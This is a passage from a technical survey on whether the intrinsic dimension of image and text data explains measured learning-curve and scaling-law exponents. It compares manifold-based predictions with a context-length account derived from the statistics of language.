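Brown and colleagues' evidence for separation comes from generative networks. These networks transform random noise continuously, so they cannot produce a set with gaps. Brown and colleagues trained one network per class, using the same total computation as one network trained on the whole dataset. On MNIST this improved a standard image-quality score from 19.1 to 13.5 (lower is better), while splitting the data at random worsened it to 23.7. The results for CIFAR-100 went the other way, which they attribute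 to the small number of images per class.

They also applied the Levina–Bickel formula to each class separately. The estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset they examined except SVHN. In CIFAR-100, three networks were less accurate on the classes with higher estimates, but the correlation was only about −0.25, so dimension accounts for 6% to 8% of the variation in accuracy. Giving the classes with higher estimates more weight in training raised a network's accuracy from 61.4% to 61.8%.

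Pooling such classes into one estimate can be misleading. Brown and colleagues combined 64,000 generated images with an estimated dimension of 22 and another 64,000 with an estimated dimension of 3, and the estimate for the combined set was 5. The estimator averages logarithms before inverting, which amounts to taking a harmonic mean, and the harmonic mean of 22 and 3 is 5.3. Ignoring constants, the distance to the nearest example is about 0.6 in the 22-dimensional half and 0.03 in the other, which averages 0.3, whereas data with a uniform dimension of 5.3 would give about 0.1. The pooled estimate therefore understates the difficulty of learning the high-dimensional classes.

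This is evidence against the assumption that data lie on a single manifold of fixed dimension, which theorems such as those using the chart construction of Chen and colleagues make. It does not affect theorems based on covering numbers, because the Minkowski dimension of a finite union is the largest dimension among its parts.

### Language

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as a vector. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether these vectors could lie on a manifold. They counted the tokens within distance r of a given token and plotted the count against r on logarithmic axes. On a manifold that doesn't curve sharply, the slope is constant and equals the manifold's dimension, so a significant change in slope is evidence against such a manifold.

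The test rejected the manifold hypothesis at 68 of the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2, and at between 33 and 54 tokens of three other models. That is about one token in a thousand, which is the false-alarm rate expected at a significance level of 0.001 without a correction for the number of tests. But the smallest p-values, which include a correction, lie between 5 × 10^(-9) and 3 × 10^(-7), so chance cannot explain all the rejections. A weaker hypothesis lets the slope fall as r grows, as it does for a thickened cube. The test rejected it at no more than 19 tokens in any model and at none in Pythia.

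The local dimensions vary far more than these counts suggest. In Mistral 7B, the estimated dimension at small radii was below 9 for a quarter of the tokens and above 220 for another quarter. The median fell from 48 at small radii to 6 at larger ones. In Llemma 7B it fell from 4,096, the full number of coordinates, to 11. No method could reliably measure thousands of dimensions from Llemma's 32,016 tokens, so the figures for small radii are weak evidence about the shape of the set. Robinson and colleagues also had to choose the largest radius to test by inspecting plots, because the reach is difficult to estimate. If the true reach is smaller than their estimate, the vectors could still lie on a very sharply curved manifold.

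Schulte and Rügamer point out that a vocabulary is finite, so its vectors have dimension zero, as do the activations that finite sequences of tokens produce. This fact has little bearing on how fast error falls as the training set grows, because the dimension becomes zero only at scales fine enough to separate the possible texts. A text of 100 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary can take about 10^470 forms, too many for any training set to reach those scales.

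## Do measured learning curves have the exponents that dimension predicts?

The dimension formulas fit measured learning curves well in synthetic experiments, where researchers choose the dimension themselves, but only loosely on real images and text. Even agreement on real data is weak evidence for the formulas, because the exponent depends on the ratio of the target's smoothness to the data's dimension, and those experiments do not measure smoothness separately.

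### Kernel methods on two image datasets

Spigler and colleagues measured learning curves for kernel regression and kernel classification on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The labels, +1 or −1, separated odd from even digits in MNIST and two groups of five classes in CIFAR-10. The test error fell as about n^(-0.4) on MNIST and n^(-0.1) on CIFAR-10, so halving the error takes about 6 times as many images on MNIST and 1,000 times as many on CIFAR-10. The exponents were nearly the same for regression and classification, and for Gaussian and Laplace kernels.

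To explain these numbers, Spigler and colleagues studied targets drawn at random with a chosen number of derivatives, s, which plays the role of β. Such a target can be treated as a sum of waves. Examples spaced n^(-1/d) apart can determine the waves with frequencies up to about n^(1/d), and the finer waves remain as error. The total squared size of the waves beyond frequency w falls as w^(-2s), so the squared error falls as n^(-2s/d), the usual exponent for noiseless labels. Spigler and colleagues proved this for examples on a regular grid. In simulations with random points on spheres, the measured exponents approached the same values as n grew.

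The kernel also limits the exponent, which cannot exceed 2(1 + 1/d) for a Laplace kernel, however smooth the target is. The measured exponents are far below 2, which may be why the choice of kernel made no difference.

Given a dimension d, we can convert each measured exponent α into a smoothness, s = αd/2. Spigler and colleagues took d to be about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10, because the distance between nearest neighbours fell as n^(-1/15) and n^(-1/35). The table compares the smoothness these dimensions imply with the smoothness we would need if d were the number of pixel values.

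| Dataset | Measured α | d from neighbour distances | Implied s | Pixel values | Implied s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 | 15 | 3 | 784 | 157 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 35 | 1.75 | 3,072 | 154 |

The target is very unlikely to have more than 150 derivatives, so the pixel count is almost certainly the wrong dimension. But this does not show that 15 and 35 are right, because we can compute a value of s for any dimension. Pope and colleagues' estimates from 20 neighbours, 13 and 26, give s = 2.6 and 1.3, which are just as plausible.

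The implied smoothness is also hard to interpret. If a margin separates odd from even digits, the target is constant around every image and so is infinitely differentiable along the data. A smoothness of 3 can then only describe how the target varies at the spacing of the available examples.

Spigler and colleagues also predicted the exponents without using a dimension. A kernel method learns the kernel's basic patterns, called eigenfunctions, roughly in order, and n examples are enough for about the first n. The squared error is therefore about the size of the part of the target that lies beyond the n-th pattern. They estimated the patterns from the images and measured how much of the labels each one accounted for. The predicted exponents were 0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR-10, close to the measured 0.4 and 0.1. Because the calculation uses the labels as well as the images, it captures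 the combined effect of smoothness and dimension but cannot separate them.

### Networks that learn from other networks

The cleanest tests train student networks to imitate a teacher, a network with random weights that labels the data. The experimenter can set the dimension by choosing how many inputs the teacher depends on. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) used this design to study how the loss falls with the number of parameters, W, when data are unlimited. The exponent for W is not the learning-curve exponent, although similar reasoning applies to both.

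They predict that the loss falls as W^(-4/d). A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function. Suppose that W parameters let it fit about W separate pieces, so that each piece covers a region of width about W^(-1/d). A linear function differs from a smooth target by about the square of this width, so the squared error scales as the fourth power of the width, which is W^(-4/d). This is the exponent 2β/d with β = 2. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, has the same exponent because it also grows quadratically near its minimum.

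Sharma and Kaplan varied the number of teacher inputs from 2 to 19 and trained students of many sizes for each. They estimated the dimension by applying the TwoNN formula to the activations in the students' last hidden layer, and 4/α matched this estimate closely. The estimates were usually a little lower than the actual number of inputs, so 4/α matched that number less well. Either the estimator was biased, or the random teachers barely used some of their inputs. When they raised the error to a power p instead of squaring it, the exponent followed the predicted 2p/d.

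A variation on this experiment shows that the dimension of the data does not determine the exponent by itself. Sharma and Kaplan added up the outputs of three teachers, each with its own three inputs. The data then had nine dimensions, and the dimension estimated from the activations was also about nine. But 4/α was about three, the dimension of each teacher's input, because a student can learn the three functions separately. The exponent was therefore about three times as large as the formula gives for d = 9. This is another case where a sum of simple functions is easier to learn, and for such targets the formula gives only a lower limit on α.

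On real data, results for small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 matched the prediction well, but the exponent is uncertain because the networks overfitted even at the smallest sizes. The power laws were less clear on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and SVHN.

For language models, the prediction was far from exact. GPT-2 models have a measured exponent α of about 0.076 in the number of parameters, which implies a dimension 4/α of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan estimated a dimension above 90 for the activations of a model with 117 million parameters. The measured exponent is still above the predicted lower limit, since 4/90 is about 0.044. Their estimate also depended heavily on how they sampled the text. The activations for 1,024 tokens from one passage had a dimension of only about 7.

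### Four regimes, and networks trained on images

A measured exponent can depend on dimension only in some regimes. Bahri and colleagues distinguish four, according to whether the number of examples or the size of the network limits performance.

| What grows | What stays fixed | How the loss approaches its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | A small network | 1/n |
| Network width | A small dataset | 1/width |
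| Examples | A very large network | n^(-α), where α depends on the data |
| Parameters | A very large dataset | W^(-α), where α depends on the data |

The first two rows are the regimes that Bahri and colleagues call variance-limited. In these regimes, the loss approaches that of the same network with unlimited data, or of an infinitely wide network with the same data. The gap comes from random fluctuations, whose variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n or 1/width. Bahri and colleagues found slopes close to 1 for fully connected and convolutional networks on several datasets. An exponent of 1 therefore gives no information about the dimension of the data, and a straight line fitted across two regimes gives an exponent that matches neither regime.

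The last two rows are resolution-limited, meaning that more examples or parameters let the network divide the data into smaller regions, as in Bahri and colleagues' nearest-example theorem. In their teacher–student experiments, the exponent for the number of examples was close to 4/d. On standard image datasets, they plotted 4/α against the intrinsic dimension for two kinds of convolutional network and described the relationship as less clear.

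Bahri and colleagues also changed the labels and the inputs separately. Merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader categories changed the error but had no visible effect on the exponent, while adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images had a strong effect on it. They conclude that networks may mostly learn the structure of the inputs, whatever the task.

The experiments don't support so strong a conclusion. In Sharma and Kaplan's sum of three teachers, the inputs were the same as for a general function of nine variables, but the exponent was about three times as large, so the target can strongly affect the exponent. Merging classes is a mild change to the target, since most boundaries between the original classes remain boundaries between the categories. Noise raises the dimension, but it also hides details of the images and may raise the lowest achievable loss. Bahri and colleagues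 also found that the exponent grew with the width of the network up to a point, which would not happen if the exponent depended on the data alone.

The Lipschitz assumption predicts exponents that are much too small for large image networks. Spigler and colleagues cite measured exponents of 0.3 to 0.5 for leading ImageNet classifiers. Pope and colleagues' highest dimension estimate is 43. If we treat the loss as a squared error, that dimension gives α = 2/43, or about 0.05, for noiseless labels and a Lipschitz target. Matching the measured range would require a target with a smoothness of about 6 to 11, or with some other structure.

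### Language models

Havrilla and Liao tested the formula on text. They trained transformers with 125 million parameters on three datasets: web pages (OpenWebText), SQL database code, and TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models. They varied the amount of training data by a factor of a thousand. They assumed a Lipschitz target, so the predicted exponent is 2/(2+d).

Text has no natural distance, so they estimated its dimension from a trained model's activations. They ran passages of 1,024 tokens through the model, took 32 random tokens from each, and applied the Levina–Bickel formula with 20 neighbours to their last-layer activations. The estimated dimension of OpenWebText was about 15.6, which predicts an exponent of 0.114.

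All three measured exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15. The predictions were within 0.02 of them, usually slightly too high. TinyStories had the largest exponent and OpenWebText the smallest. The predictions reflected the simplicity of TinyStories, which had the lowest estimated dimension.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the measured exponents were so close together. A constant guess of 0.125 for every dataset would have been within 0.025 of each one. The choice of activations also moves the prediction by about as much as the error it has to beat:

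- Estimates fell from 15.9 for very short sequences to 12.9 for sequences of about 1,024 tokens, which raises the predicted exponent from 0.112 to 0.134.
- Doubling the width of the model's activations raised the estimate for OpenWebText from 15.6 to 18.7, which lowers the prediction to 0.097.
- With Sharma and Kaplan's estimate of more than 90 for a similar model, the prediction would be below 0.022.

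The difference between 15.6 and 90 may come partly from the sampling. Sharma and Kaplan took one token from each text, so a token's nearest neighbours always came from other texts. Havrilla and Liao took 32 per text, so some of a token's nearest neighbours may be from the same text.

Some of the loss can also never disappear, because the next word is not fully predictable. The theory concerns the excess above this floor, but Havrilla and Liao fitted a line to the logarithm of the total test loss. Suppose the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.38 when the data grow tenfold, which gives a fitted exponent of 0.10. If the floor is 1.0, the excess falls from 2.0 to 1.38, which gives an exponent of 0.16. With a Lipschitz target and noisy labels, these exponents imply d = 18 and d = 10.5, respectively.

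Their formula for model size fits less well. For a Lipschitz target, it predicts an exponent of 2/d, or 0.13 at d = 15.6, but the measured exponent for GPT-2 is 0.076.

One of their comparisons doesn't require estimating smoothness or dimension. If the loss falls as W^(-a), where W is the number of parameters and a = 2β/d, then the exponent 2β/(2β+d) for the number of examples equals a/(1+a). For GPT-2, a = 0.076, so the predicted exponent is 0.070, and the measured one is 0.095. For Chinchilla, a later family of language models, a = 0.34, so the predicted exponent is 0.25, and the measured one is 0.28.

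The error for GPT-2 matters because a/(1+a) is always smaller than a. Without label noise, the two exponents would be equal, so the exponent for examples cannot be larger in either version. Sharma and Kaplan note that it is slightly larger in almost all published measurements, contrary to classical theory.

### One exponent, two unknowns

The exponent depends on β and d only through their ratio, so a learning curve alone cannot determine either one. The table shows the dimension that a measured exponent of 0.1 would imply under different assumptions.

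| What falls as n^(-0.1) | Assumed smoothness β | Implied dimension d |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, noiseless labels | 1 | 10 |
| Squared error, noisy labels | 1 | 18 |
| Squared error, noiseless labels | 1 | 20 |
| Squared error, noisy labels | 2 | 36 |
| Squared error, noiseless labels | 2 | 40 |

An independent estimate of d is therefore not enough to test the theory. If the estimate were 36 instead of 18, the formula would predict the same exponent with β = 2 instead of β = 1. Havrilla and Liao acknowledge that β = 1 is a simplifying assumption and that a better estimate of the smoothness β would probably improve their predictions. A better estimate could also make them worse. Their measured exponents fit a dimension of 15.6 with β = 1, and would fit a dimension of 90 with β close to 6.

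Teacher–student experiments avoid the problem because the experimenter can change the dimension while building the target the same way each time. For images, we could try to estimate the smoothness from how quickly labels change with distance, but class labels jump from one value to another. Smoothness is even harder to estimate for text, where the target is the probability of each possible next token. A long context usually occurs only once, so we see one outcome rather than the probabilities.

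Inferring a dimension from the exponent and then treating the two as agreeing is also circular. Sharma and Kaplan warned that their theory would be tautological for real data without an independent measurement of the dimension. Miñoza, Legara and Monterola (2026), in *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning*, nevertheless compute d = 2/α from published exponents and get values from 5.3 for mathematical data to 26.3 for language. The language value comes from GPT-2's exponent of 0.076, which gives 53 under the formula 4/α. The two values differ only because one formula assumes β = 1 and the other β = 2, and neither is a measurement of the dimension of text. By Miñoza and colleagues' own inequality, 2/α is only a lower bound on the dimension. Their synthetic experiments are not circular, because they set the dimension themselves.

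The theorems also give upper bounds on the error, so a measured curve that falls faster than the formula predicts does not contradict them. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) extends the exponent 2β/(2β+d) to transformers that use only a few of their many subnetworks for each token, and presents the result as a conservative baseline.

### Predicting the exponent from the statistics of text

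Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent for language models without using a dimension. In their account, more training text helps mainly by letting a model use words farther back in the context.

The argument starts with how much text a model needs before it can learn anything from a token t places back. Some pairs of tokens occur t places apart more often than chance would produce. Let the strength of the strongest such pattern fall as t^(-κ). In a sample of n tokens, random fluctuations in the counts have size about n^(-1/2), and they hide any weaker pattern. A pattern at distance t therefore becomes visible when n reaches about t^(2κ). Turning this around, n tokens let a model look back about

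t* = n^(1/(2κ))

places. If κ = 0.88, making patterns visible at twice the distance takes 3.4 times as much text.

The second step is how much a longer context helps. The conditional entropy H(t) is the lowest average loss that any model can reach when it sees only the previous t tokens. Suppose it falls towards its limit as t^(-γ). A model that makes full use of the last t* tokens and nothing earlier has a loss of about H(t*), so its excess loss falls as

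n^(-γ/(2κ))

The third step is to assume that the model quickly learns to use the tokens it can already look back to. If the error within that range falls as n^(-δ), the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2κ). Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for kernel methods, shallow networks and models that only count short sequences. For these methods, a longer context means a higher-dimensional input, so they again face the curse of dimensionality.

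They measured κ by counting pairs of tokens. The conditional entropy is harder to measure because most long contexts never repeat, so they used the losses of models trained on as much text as possible, which are upper bounds on H(t). They fitted γ only at short distances, where the losses had stopped falling as data were added. The results were similar for several transformer designs, for Mamba (a different kind of network) and for a method that looks up sequences in the training text.

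| Dataset | γ | κ | Predicted α | Fitted α, 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.177–0.195 (first 5 points), 0.149–0.175 (first 12) |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.132–0.155 (first 5 points), 0.147–0.161 (first 8) |

On TinyStories, training on ten times as much text should let the model use 3.7 times as much context and cut its excess loss by 35%. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it should let the model use 3.4 times as much context and cut its excess loss by 28%.

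For each sample size, separate models were trained with several context lengths, and the exponents were fitted to the lowest losses. They agree with the predictions, but the TinyStories exponent decreases as the fit includes larger samples. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to break down once t* approaches the model's maximum context length.

Cagnetta and colleagues also tested a more detailed prediction. The loss for predictions from t previous tokens should depend on n only through n/t^(2κ), apart from a factor of t^(-γ). If so, the learning curves for different context lengths should fall on one curve after rescaling. For most models they did, and the match became visibly worse when κ was outside its measured range. The curves of one exception, a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories, matched best with κ around 0.65. That value would predict an exponent of 0.25, although the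 exponent of the model's overall loss was compatible with 0.185. They leave this discrepancy unexplained.

To check the third step, they looked at predictions from at most 12 previous tokens, once the sample was at least ten times larger than those distances require. The remaining error fell faster than n^(-0.185) at every distance. But they had to estimate each curve's floor from the same data, choosing the value that made the points lie closest to a straight line on logarithmic axes. As in the earlier example, a higher estimated floor gives a larger exponent.

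The formula has no free parameters once γ and κ are known, but measuring them involves some choices. For WikiText, κ is fitted only to distances up to 32 tokens, because the pattern strengths fall at a different rate beyond that, and γ is fitted to only three points. The fits for γ and α also assume that the floor the loss eventually approaches is negligible. Correcting for a non-zero floor would raise both exponents, so the agreement might survive.

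The tests only reached t* values of a few tens of tokens. If the same power laws continued, looking back 1,000 times as far would take about 190,000 times as much text. Cagnetta and colleagues say it is open whether the account holds for industrial models, which train on more than a trillion tokens and take contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. The exponent is also not a limit for every learner. In simple artificial languages, convolutional networks can learn faster than the pair counts suggest, because they apply the same weights at every position.

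### Which measurements would separate the accounts?

The measured exponents alone do not favour either account. The formula 2/(2+d) also gives the range predicted for WikiText, 0.116 to 0.166, for dimensions between 10 and 15. The measurements differ from each other by more than the two accounts' predictions do. On TinyStories, Havrilla and Liao's exponent was below 0.15, while most of the intervals that Cagnetta and colleagues report lie above it. The two groups used different models, and Cagnetta and colleagues adjusted the training settings for each sample size.

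Cagnetta and colleagues mention two other explanations. In one, proposed by Michaud and colleagues in 2023, a model acquires many separate skills, some needed much more often than others. Suppose the r-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to r^(-(1+a)), and a model learns a skill after seeing it a fixed number of times. After n examples, it has learned about the first n^(1/(1+a)) skills. Its error is the total frequency of the remaining skills, which is about n^(-a/(1+a)). If each skill also takes a fixed number of parameters, the error of a model with W parameters falls as W^(-a) when data are plentiful. The exponents for n and W are then related in the same way as when the data lie on a manifold, so Havrilla and Liao's comparison for GPT-2 and Chinchilla cannot distinguish this explanation from one based on dimension.

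The other explanation, by Liu and colleagues in 2025, relies on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has coordinates, so the features interfere with each other. Wider networks have less interference. This could explain a power law in model size, but it doesn't directly give an exponent for the number of examples.

Breaking the loss down by context length and by frequency would be more informative than another overall exponent. If models learn skills in order of frequency, they should learn two equally common patterns at about the same sample size, even if one links neighbouring tokens and the other links tokens 30 places apart. If the bottleneck is how far back a model can look, it should learn the longer pattern later. In that case, limiting a model's context to T tokens should also make its learning curve flatten at about T^(2κ) training tokens. On TinyStories,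 doubling T should multiply that number by 3.4. Dimension and smoothness alone give no reason to expect an increase of that size.

Testing the effect of dimension requires changing it while holding the other quantities fixed. Artificial languages make this possible in principle, and Cagnetta and colleagues cite earlier ones in which the experimenter can set γ and κ independently. One could train the same transformer on several such languages and estimate the dimension of its activations for each. If the learning-curve exponent followed γ/(2κ) while the estimated dimension stayed the same, dimension could not be the cause unless the smoothness of the target also changed to compensate. If languages with equal γ and κ but different dimensions had different exponents, the account based on context length would be incomplete.
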